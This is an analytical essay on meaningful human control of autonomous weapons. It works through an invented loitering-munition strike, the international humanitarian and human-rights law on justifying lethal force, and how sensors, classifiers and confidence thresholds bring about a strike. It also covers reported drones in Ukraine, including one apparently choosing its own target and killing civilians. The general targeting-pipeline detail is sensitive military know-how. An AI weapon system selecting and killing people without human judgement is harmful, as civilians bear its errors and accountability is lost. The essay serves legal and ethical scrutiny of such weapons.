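# Human control of autonomous weapons and the explanation of force used against a person

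## What it means to explain a use of force

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator doing so. Selecting and engaging means choosing a particular target and applying force to it. Some autonomous weapons are already in service. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), names two mobile types that strike without a human approving the specific target: the Harpy, which flies over a wide area looking for something to attack, and a kind of sea mine that launches a torpedo. States have discussed rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according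 to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns how much human control their use needs, and when. One way to approach this question is through explanation. When an autonomous weapon strikes a person, someone may have to explain why it struck that person and how the strike came about. The control humans had at the time limits what anyone can truthfully say.

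In an invented case, a company commander has reports that armed fighters use a road between two villages after dusk. She releases a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searches it with its own sensors and dives when it finds a target. She has set it to search four kilometres of the road for forty minutes. Its target profile, the set of features by which its sensors identify a target, is a person on foot with a long, rifle-like object. Twenty-five minutes later it dives on a man walking alone and kills him. Nobody at the command post had seen him before the strike, and nobody there knows what the long object he was carrying was.

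Explaining a use of lethal force against a person means establishing why he was targeted, why he was attacked at that moment, what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, and who decided that he should die.

The people who ask these questions want different things from the answers. Before she releases the munition, the commander needs a forecast of what it will strike on this road and what it might mistake for a rifle. An investigator wants the sequence of events, including the software version and who entered the profile. A court wants to know what the commander knew and believed, and whether that met the legal tests for an attack. The man's family want to know why he is dead and whether anyone actually thought he was a fighter.

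Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that we must know why an explanation matters and who is owed it before we can say what makes it adequate. He is writing about the use of AI to govern, but the argument also applies to the use of force. An engineer on the investigating team might be satisfied with a file of classification scores from which the family could learn nothing. Lazar also holds that those in power need not explain every decision as they make it, so long as they can do so when called on, and that whether an account of the general system is enough depends partly on the stakes. The life of the man on the road was at stake, which is a reason to want an account of this strike and not only of how the munition usually performs.

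### The causal account and the justification

Two quite different things can answer the question "why did the munition kill him?"

One kind of explanation is a causal account, a true description of the events, inputs and computations that led to the strike. Such an account might begin with an infrared camera registering, at 19:25, an upright warm figure with an elongated shape across it. The classifier, the part of the software that sorts sensor data into categories, then gives "armed person" a score above the threshold for attack. The guidance system locks on, and the munition dives.

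The other kind of explanation is a justification, which gives a person's reasons for deciding that this force was lawful and warranted. The commander might say that two sources had reported fighters on the road at that hour, that farmers stayed indoors after dusk, and that she therefore judged anyone out there with a rifle to be a fighter.

A causal account can be complete and still contain no reason of this second sort. The length of the object helped to cause the strike, but it is a reason to kill the man carrying it only if a person judges that an object of that length, in that place, shows something about him. A log entry such as "armed person, 0.91" can be mistaken for such a reason, but it only records the output of a calculation. Whoever set the threshold may have judged it permissible to kill a man who scores 0.91, or nobody may have made that judgement.

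The weapon can supply data for the causal account (images, timings, scores, the position of the aircraft), but the justification has to come from a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour the act, from normative reasons, which favour it in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer. An earlier entry, *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation*, describes a character called Galahad whose reasons rest on false beliefs and crazy desires, so they explain what he does without justifying it. The commander could be in a milder version of his position. If her two sources were really one man repeating a rumour, her reasons would still explain why she released the munition, but they would be much weaker support for having done so. She therefore has to state her reasons, and someone else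 has to be able to test them.

The justification also has to fit the causal account. Suppose that the commander's reasons were excellent and the man was in fact a fighter, but the munition had locked on to a warm fence post behind him. Her reasons would then not explain why he died. Lazar argues more generally that fair procedure should guard against decisions that are justified only by accident, as well as against unjustified ones. A use of force is fully explicable when people can give both a causal account and a justification and can check them, including against each other.

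### The weapon or the armed force

People who say "it must explain itself" about a strike like this may mean the munition or the army that released it. Both readings make sense, which is probably why people so often miss the ambiguity.

Engineers tend to use "explanation" to mean an explanation of the machine's behavior. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) defines explainability as an autonomous agent's ability to produce records of its decisions with understandable reasoning for them. Operators could use such explanations to notice their own errors, developers to fix faults, and judges to assign liability after an accident. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, similarly ask that weapons have both interpretability, meaning that operators get humanly understandable information about how the machine processes data, and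 explainability, meaning an account of the reasons why the machine suggests or is about to take a course of action. "Reasons" here can only mean whatever in the data and the program produced the output. All of this information is useful and contributes to the causal account.

When lawyers ask for an explanation of a use of force, they have to mean one from the armed force, because the weapon has no legal obligations. The Group of Governmental Experts negotiates on these weapons in Geneva. Its *Rolling text* (2025) says that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

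If the duty to explain fell on the munition, an army could discharge it by buying better software, and no officer would ever have to explain anything. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) supports this worry. It compares the explanations that AI systems generate for their users with the role of reason-giving in law, where having to give reasons influences human decision-makers and restrains their judgement. It identifies four functions of reason-giving and finds that machine-generated explanations can serve only one of them, which is to enhance the decision-maker's authority. The paper is about a general right to explanation, not weapons, but its finding would apply to a munition that could output a fluent paragraph on why the man it targeted looked dangerous. The explanation would make the strike seem better founded even though nobody had weighed the reasons for it.

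An explanation must still cover the machine's part in the use of force. Officers who are willing to answer but cannot find out what happened will sincerely say that "the system identified an armed fighter" and be unable to support it. A system is explainable if the people responsible for it can understand its outputs well enough to account for them, and traceable if they can reconstruct its data, design history and decisions from records. Officers need both properties to answer honestly. Lazar adds that, for accountability, an explanation must also show what each human decision-maker contributed to the outcome.

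### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The munition over the road is an autonomous weapon, even though the commander chose the road, the hour and the target profile. Under the wording states have provisionally negotiated, a system still qualifies when a human operator has set the target's parameters. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states not to narrow the definition.

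Amoroso and Tamburrini find that the definitions used by the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and the organisations campaigning for a ban all centre on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The British Ministry of Defence for some time used a far more demanding definition. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction, which a House of Lords committee called "out of step" with the definition generally agreed elsewhere. A munition that matches shapes to a profile does not understand intent, so under the British definition the road strike would presumably not have involved an autonomous weapon. That seems the wrong result if the concern is explanation, because it becomes hard to answer who picked this man as soon as no person did, however simple the software.

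### Five levels of control

Several arrangements fall between a soldier aiming a rifle and the munition over the road. Writers on the subject often borrow a scale from Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapted the scale from research on how people supervise machinery. The middle column below gives a version of the road case for each level.

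| Level | The road case at that level | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | An operator watches the man through the camera, considers who he might be and decides to strike | The ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | The screen marks three people on the road and the operator picks this one | Could be acceptable, if the operator really deliberates |
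| 3. A program selects a target and a human must approve | The munition marks the man and circles until the operator consents | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | The munition marks the man and dives after ten seconds unless the operator stops it | Unacceptable |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks with no human involved | The case as first told | Unacceptable |

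Sharkey rejects level 3 even though a human must approve an attack before it happens. His objection is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. He adds that level 4, where an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

The commander might object to being placed at the lowest level of human control, since she made many of the decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who use a slightly modified version of the scale, acknowledge this in their description of level 5, where the program attacks "on the basis of the mission goals" that humans defined at the planning or activation stage. Her attack still counts as level 5 because the scale measures only who deals with the individual target. A munition that searches four kilometres for forty minutes therefore gets the same score as one that searches a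 province for a month. This is a weakness in the scale, and anyone who thinks that limits set in advance can amount to adequate control will want a second measure as well.

A high level of control does not guarantee a correct decision either. In one of Sharkey's examples of hasty reasoning, a human observer sees men loading muckrakes on to a truck and takes the rakes for rifles. In another, an observer sees a man firing a gun and judges him hostile, when a quick look around would have shown that he was shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An operator at level 1 could have made the same kind of error and killed the man on the road.

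The level 1 operator and the level 5 commander can give different explanations afterwards. The operator can say "I took the object for a rifle because he held it across his chest", and an investigator can compare that with the video. The commander can defend the release and the profile, but she can say nothing about this man in particular, because she did not know that he existed. She can only argue that her justification covered everyone who would match the profile on that road in those forty minutes, and therefore covered him. Much of the disagreement about human control is over whether that argument is good enough.

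### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates the debate, entered it in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a paper in which the British campaigning organisation Article 36 criticised its own government's policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors alone could be "entirely legal", provided that its controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people responsible would need adequate information, including why any specific object had been suggested as a target. A human would have to start the attack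 by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the term, though Amoroso and Tamburrini note an earlier use in writing on robotic warfare from 2001–2002.

The meaning of "meaningful human control" was left open partly by design. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes (Moyes was managing partner of Article 36) rest the idea on two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and that a human who presses "fire" when a computer prompts it, without understanding, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They leave what lies between these points open to negotiation, and treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the term still has to be defined.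 UNIDIR had already noted in 2014 that the phrase was being used without the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over each attack and another control over the weapon system, which some thought good design and reliable functioning could provide. It doubted that a precise definition was necessary, since IHL manages with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Amoroso and Tamburrini call this openness "constructive ambiguity" and count it among the reasons for the phrase's success. As a result, a government that would permit the road strike and one that would ban it can both endorse meaningful human control.

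Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, proposes a minimum condition for any version of the idea. People must be able to cite human judgement as a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. She means "key part" only in the ordinary sense of a factor people would mention first when making sense of what happened. The road case shows that people could still disagree about whether a strike meets this condition. Anyone would point to the commander to explain why there was a munition over the road. But if asked why it killed this man and not the next one along, many people would point first to the classifier's reading of a long object that no human had looked at, and on that answer the strike fails the condition. A defender of the commander would point instead to the profile, which a human had set.

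## What the law requires someone to justify when a person is attacked

The commander's defence rests on a judgement she made before anyone appeared on the road. Whether that judgement can be enough depends first on what the law requires her to justify. In an armed conflict, most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted it, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The Protocol covers wars between states. If the fighters on the road belong to a rebel group, customary law applies instead, and its rules on the points below are much the same.

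### Fighters and civilians

Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and Article 51(2) forbids attacks on the civilian population and on individual civilians. A member of the enemy's armed forces, other than a medic or chaplain, is a lawful target because of his status, even when he is asleep or cooking dinner. The attacker does not have to show that he was dangerous. Under Article 51(3), a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities.

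The commander could therefore justify killing the man on the ground that he belonged to the enemy force or that he was a civilian taking part in the fighting at that moment. An infrared image shows neither fact. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants them for his own gain. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts, even though his movements could be the same.

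Much the same is true of a man with a rifle on a road. How strongly the rifle suggests that he is a fighter depends on local facts, such as how many shepherds carry one and whether people there keep to a curfew. The commander's justification rests mainly on her belief that farmers stayed indoors after dusk, which an investigator could test by asking in the two villages.

Some states accept broader inferences. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that some presume anyone inside a defined area of heavy fighting to be a target. Some also count height, age, gait and assigned gender as evidence that a person is a combatant. IHL does not explicitly prohibit such indicators, but the study finds that relying on them alone is arguably not enough. The commander's profile, a person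 on foot with a long object, is an indicator of this kind, so it needs the facts about the road and the hour to support it.

### Doubt about a person's status

Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The Protocol does not state how much doubt triggers this requirement. In the ICRC's reading, the attacker has to ask whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, given the conditions and restraints of the situation.

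The presumption fits awkwardly with the road case, because nobody had doubts about this man before he died, since nobody knew he was there. The classifier's score of 0.91 does not settle the matter, even if it was perfectly calibrated, because it measures only how likely he was to be armed. The software had no information about how likely an armed man on that road was to be a civilian.

The commander can still apply the presumption in advance to everyone who might match the profile. Before releasing the munition, she would ask whether a man with a long object, on that road at that hour, could well be a civilian. If so, the presumption protects everyone who matches, and she should not release it. But by deciding early, she loses evidence that a soldier watching the man through binoculars might have had, such as seeing him stop to whistle for a dog.

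### Surrender and incapacity

Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight. They include anyone in the enemy's hands, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

The attacker needs to know one person's condition at a particular moment, and that condition can change within seconds. Even human observers disagree about the signs. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a sign of a wish to negotiate. It also warns that a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

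Suppose the man on the road was a fighter after all, and when he heard the munition overhead, he held his rifle above his head in both hands to surrender. He would still have matched the profile, and the commander's reasons for thinking that men on that road were fighters would have been correct. But those reasons would not have justified killing him, because surrender is an individual act, often made in response to the attack itself. The rule against attacking people who surrender is the hardest one to satisfy with a judgement about a whole group.

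The wording of Article 41 offers her a defence. It protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, and she could say that nobody was in a position to recognise this. But that is true only because she chose a weapon that could not detect a surrender and put nobody there to watch. The ICRC goes further, arguing that using such weapons against people may, depending on the circumstances, breach Article 40's ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, particularly if an army uses them in swarms.

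### Harm to bystanders

The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Whoever plans or decides on the attack must make this comparison beforehand, so the relevant facts are who else is likely to be nearby and what the strike is likely to achieve.

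A fighter's own death does not count as a harm in this comparison. If the man was a lawful target, the rule did not protect him, though it did protect his daughter if she was walking ten metres behind him.

The commander knew neither of the relevant facts about the actual strike. She could reduce the uncertainty about bystanders by choosing a small warhead and a stretch of road away from houses. The military advantage is harder to judge in advance. A courier on his way to a planned ambush and a man going home for the winter would both match the profile, but killing the courier might achieve a good deal and killing the other man almost nothing. The advantage can also disappear while the munition is in the air. If the fighters had agreed to a local truce at 19:10, a judgement she made at 19:00 would have been out of date when the munition dived at 19:25.

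### Precautions and the duty to cancel

Article 57 is the closest the law of targeting comes to a duty to find out who is being attacked. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

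Given these duties, an investigator can ask whether anyone checked that the commander's two sources were independent. The investigator can also ask whether a drone with a camera and an operator was available that evening and, if so, why she did not use it. She cannot answer the second question by saying that the loitering munition gave her no chance to look. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible, and that the rules may require the attacker to choose the other weapon.

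Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. According to a contribution published by the IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, the duty to take precautions usually lasts until the attack is carried out and sometimes continues during it. If a villager telephoned the command post at 19:20 to say that men were out shooting wild boar, the commander would have to call the munition back, which she could not do without a radio link.

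Whether she must have that link is disputed. As Boulanin and colleagues report, some states infer from the duty to cancel that a human must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. Others reply that this would make many existing missiles potentially unlawful, since nobody can recall them after launch, and that a human supervisor may add little when the fighting moves at machine speed. The objectors are right that Article 57 requires only what is feasible. But the commander had all afternoon to choose a weapon, unlike someone defending a ship against an incoming missile, so what was feasible for her includes the alternatives she had then.

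### Who has to make these judgements

Article 57(2)(a) is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only commanders above a particular level. The IIHL contribution finds no basis for this in the text and ties the duty to a person's authority and practical ability to take the precaution. On that view, the duty would bind a company commander who picks the road, the hour and the weapon. But she may not have written the target profile. If an engineer decided years earlier what would count as a rifle-like object, that engineer made part of the judgement about the man without knowing anything about the road.

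States disagree about how much of the evaluation required by IHL a machine may do. Boulanin and colleagues describe one camp that reads IHL as a set of duties for humans, who must make the evaluations themselves. Another camp cares mainly about effects and would in principle let a machine make some of the evaluations if this led to fewer unlawful deaths. Under a third, intermediate position, humans remain responsible but may rely on machines, and are perhaps expected to where that would reduce harm. Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in IHL.

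The two opposing camps differ less in practice for the commander than it may seem, because both expect the user to foresee whether the weapon's effects could be unlawful. The United States permits autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, but it does not claim that the weapon makes legal judgements. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020) describes the US position as being that humans can make all the necessary legal assessments before they activate the system. So on the American view, too, the commander must have had her reasons at seven o'clock.

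Better technology would change which reasons she could give. If tests had shown that a future munition distinguished fighters from shepherds more reliably than her own soldiers did, she could say that she relied on it because fewer civilians would die. That is a serious reason, and it might persuade a court that she had taken proper precautions. She would still need some grounds for thinking that the test conditions resembled those on this road.

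### What counts as one attack

Nearly all of these rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Musco Eklund cites, describes an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and space, and an operation can include many shots.

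If the commander released six munitions over the road and three of them killed someone, she could treat the evening's operation as a single attack. Her judgement would then be about the operation, and each death would be one of its expected results. In a 2019 working paper that Boulanin and colleagues quote, the United States argued for some flexibility in what counts as an attack. It stated that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all.

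The ICRC defines an attack more narrowly, counting each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack. On this view, the commander carried out three attacks, and her reasons have to hold for each of the three people. The ICRC also argues that all three attacks began when she activated the munition, because that was the last moment when a human could make the judgements the law requires.

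Boulanin and colleagues suggest other possible starting points for an attack. One is when a person comes into direct danger, which on one reading would be when the munition selects that person. Another is the act that sets the attack in motion. The amended protocol on landmines seems to take the second approach, since it applies the rules on indiscriminate attacks to the placing of a mine. If the attack on the man began only at 19:25, the duties that come with an attack would arise when no human was making decisions. Dating the attack from activation avoids this, but the commander must then judge every possible strike in advance, whoever might trigger it, across four kilometres and over forty minutes.

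Even the ICRC's definition, then, requires only a general judgement that holds for this man, not one about him in particular. "Everyone who could trigger this weapon tonight will be a lawful target" is a judgement about each person on the road, although the commander could not have named or described any of them. It is also very demanding, since a single boar hunter would make it false. The law assesses the commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, so an honest and careful mistake need not be a violation. But the more people the judgement covers, the harder it is to have good grounds for it.

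The broader definition gives the commander only limited help. It would let her combine the military advantage of several strikes when she weighs proportionality, which even the ICRC allows if the strikes form part of a concerted attack. The ICRC's example is a group of loitering munitions sent against the radars of one air-defence system. Fighters who happen to use the same road on unrelated errands are not much like parts of a system. The definition also does not let her combine civilians with fighters, because Articles 41, 50(1) and 51(2) protect people individually. A civilian who matches her profile keeps that protection even if the other eleven people who match it are fighters.

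### When the law of policing applies

Outside armed conflict, and sometimes within it, the right to life sets a different test. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits force that may kill only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot. The force must also be strictly proportionate to that purpose. "Proportionate" means something different here than in IHL, because the suspect's own life also counts. Being a member of a hostile group is not enough to justify killing him.

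The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Provisional IRA was planning an attack on Gibraltar. Soldiers of the Special Air Service, a British special forces unit, shot dead three suspects there: Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the suspects had a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. One soldier testified that McCann's arm moved across his body and that he thought McCann was reaching for the button. But none of the three was armed or carrying a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

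The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot and had good reasons for this belief, given what they had heard. It did not find that their actions in themselves violated Article 2. But by ten votes to nine, it found a violation in how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. According to *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995), the authorities had not allowed sufficiently for errors in their intelligence and had combined that intelligence with the use of soldiers trained to use lethal force. The authorities could also have stopped the suspects at the border.

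*McCann* shows that a justification has to extend back to the people who supplied the information and designed the operation. In the road case, they would include the commander's two sources and whoever wrote the profile. A good plan is not enough, because the court also needed to know why each soldier fired when he did. The soldiers could tell it what they had seen and believed. If a police force had released the munition over the road, nobody could give that kind of evidence about the man who died.

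According to Musco Eklund, the European court also requires national law to make the use of firearms depend on a careful assessment of the situation, such as the offence the particular person committed and the threat he posed. A commander who does not know that a person exists cannot make that assessment. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons that target people would likely be incompatible with the rules for law enforcement.

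The global counterpart to Article 2 is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 6 in *General comment No. 36* (2019). For law enforcement, the committee allows potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. It permits no derogation from the right to life, even in armed conflict, but considers killing that complies with IHL generally not arbitrary.

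The comment also observes that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. In the committee's view, states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless they have first established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden on the state that wants the weapon. The comment does not ban these weapons outright or state that a human must select each target. General comments carry weight as interpretations, but they do not bind states the way a treaty does.

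A commander cannot always choose which of these tests will apply to her. Musco Eklund notes that the European court has judged some Russian military operations by the standards of peacetime policing. In *Isayeva v. Russia*, it did so because Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency and had not derogated from the Convention. If the armed men on the road turned out to be smugglers and there was no armed conflict in the region, the commander would have to show that killing this man was absolutely necessary, which she could not do on the facts as told.

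### The artillery objection

Compared with *McCann*, IHL can seem to require no explanation of individual deaths. An artillery crew fires at a grid reference several kilometres away and never sees the people it hits. No article of Protocol I obliges anyone to explain afterwards why each of those people died. A shell landing on the road would have killed a fighter and a shepherd alike. If such fire is lawful, it seems odd to ask more of a commander whose munition at least scans for a weapon before it strikes.

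The objection is correct about the individual deaths. IHL has never required an attacker to identify each enemy soldier, and a rule requiring this would prohibit much of ordinary warfare. But the crew's ignorance is acceptable only because someone else has a basis for the attack. The officer who ordered the fire must be able to state what was at the grid reference, how she knew, and what civilian harm she expected. If the target was a trench held by enemy troops, that fact justifies attacking every soldier in it, even though nobody knew who they were.

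Shelling the road for forty minutes because fighters sometimes walk along it would violate Article 51(4)(a), which prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. A road that villagers also use does not become a military objective just because fighters are sometimes on it. So the comparison with artillery helps the commander only if her profile and her limits, like the trench, mark out a group whose members she has good grounds to attack. The gunner also has an advantage over her because, as the ICRC points out, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and probably will not know them.

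The explicit demands for explanation in this area concern weapons and attacks. The ICRC argues that a commander who cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects in the circumstances is in effect firing blind, and that her attack is therefore indiscriminate. She must be able to give this explanation before releasing the weapon. The UN Human Rights Committee calls on states to disclose, in general, their criteria for lethal attacks, including the legal basis for specific attacks and how they identify combatants. States must also investigate suspected violations. None of these requirements creates a right to a separate account of every death in a lawful attack.

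### How individual the justification must be

IHL requires a reason that applies to the person who was killed, even if it applies equally to a hundred others. Sometimes a commander can have such a reason without knowing anything about that person. If the road ran behind the enemy's front line, civilians had left the area months before, and only uniformed troops used it, "anyone armed on this road is an enemy soldier" would almost certainly be true. That reason would justify nearly every strike the munition could make, except on someone who was wounded or trying to surrender.

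Her case is much weaker on the road between the two villages, because people live there and she has only weak evidence that they stay indoors. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. States that would permit such weapons have to disagree with that assessment or show that they can restrict the weapons to places like the empty road.

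In law enforcement, even the empty road would not be enough to justify force. The person who decides to use force must have a reason to kill this man now, based on what he is doing and on the lack of any less harmful way to stop him. A profile written in advance can describe the kind of threat that would justify shooting, but it cannot establish that the man in front of the weapon poses that threat or that nobody could have arrested him.

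## How an autonomous weapon comes to strike a person

The commander's reasons have to hold for everyone who will match her target profile, and who matches depends on what the munition measures and computes. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) describes a sequence common to all such weapons. Sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions. Because the software derives the place and time of the strike from sensor data, people have to describe the target in terms that a sensor can register.

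### From the camera to the dive

The munition over the road first uses an infrared camera to record the heat reaching it from each direction as a grid of numbers. If the grid is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 20 degrees, each pixel covers about 28 centimetres at a distance of 500 metres. Seen from the side, a standing man is then about six pixels tall, and a metre-long rifle is about four pixels long and less than one pixel wide. The grid records the shape, brightness and position of warm objects, and after a hot day stones and fence posts can be as bright as the man. It doesn't record sound, colours that might identify a uniform, or what the man was doing before he came into view.

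Detection software then searches each image for regions that probably contain an object and draws a box around each one. Later steps work mainly with what is inside the box. If the man has forty sheep a little way behind him, a villager would know at once what he was doing there, but the sheep are outside the box. The software can also miss people, merge two who are walking close together, or box a bush. Performance figures for this step are rare. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its Avengers Labs platform, which trains models for drones, detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams. The figure covers equipment, not people, and the ministry gives no false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how often a box contains what the software reports.

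Classification gives the contents of the box a score for each category on a fixed list, perhaps "armed person", "unarmed person" and "animal". The man on the road scored 0.91 for "armed person". The later steps use these scores instead of the image, so they treat a man with a rifle and a man with a scythe identically if both score 0.91. Many classifiers make the scores add up to one, so something that belongs to no category on the list can still score highly for the one it most resembles.

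The software next compares the result with the target profile. The commander's profile might have three conditions: a high enough score for "armed person", a position on the four kilometres of road, and a time within the forty minutes. The comparison reduces the evidence to a yes or a no for each condition. If the munition's estimate of its own position is wrong by thirty metres, the software could place a man on the road when he is in his yard.

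The confidence threshold is the lowest score at which the munition will dive at a person. If it is 0.85, scores of 0.86 and 0.99 lead to the same dive, and no record of the difference remains unless the munition logs the score. Lowering the threshold leads to strikes on more fighters but also on more people who are not fighters, so whoever sets it is deciding how many wrong strikes to accept, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

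The more images the software scores, the more likely it is to misjudge a person at least once. If a camera takes thirty images a second, a man in view for ten seconds is scored 300 times. If the software wrongly scored an unarmed man above the threshold in one image out of a thousand, and these errors were independent, he would have about a 26% chance of matching at least once. In practice, an error in one image tends to make an error in the next more likely, and designers can require a match over many images. Still, the error rate per image can be a very poor guide to the error rate per person.

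Once the munition locks on, a tracker keeps the target in view while the guidance system steers towards it. A simple tracker follows whatever part of the image looks most like the part it started with, without classifying the target again. If a man raises his hands during the dive, the tracker keeps following the same patch of warm pixels. The tracker can also switch to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

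### What weapons in use can do

Weapons in Ukraine already perform most of these steps, though a person usually still chooses the target. The Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 systems in use that rely on AI and computer vision. It says they navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps, detect enemy equipment and personnel with neural networks, and lock on to a target so that they can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. The ministry also says a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging targets.

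The lock-on function, known as terminal guidance, is the best documented of these. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike near the village of Borysivka with a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee. A reconnaissance drone had found signs of a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses. The Ukrainian navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the building, and the pilot locked on and handed control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its connection near the ground, kept going and hit the outer wall, while a second drone filmed it. It was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt. Because two people had picked the building, this was not an autonomous weapon, and the crew could explain their choice.

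That seems to be the normal pattern. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls what exists "task-level autonomy".

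Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited by the military information company Janes (2026). Janes says the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Neither statement shows how many of the Hornets' targets a person had chosen first.

There is less evidence for weapons that choose their own targets. The most detailed case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times's reporting, based on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers in drones of this type, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They believe an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where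 it picked a final target of a type it had been trained to recognise.

The missing antennas show that nobody was steering these drones, but a drone flying by stored maps to a fixed point would not need an antenna either. The software is stronger evidence. The computer's data was unencrypted, and the Ukrainian experts say the code showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Neither account mentions anyone outside Ukraine checking the code.

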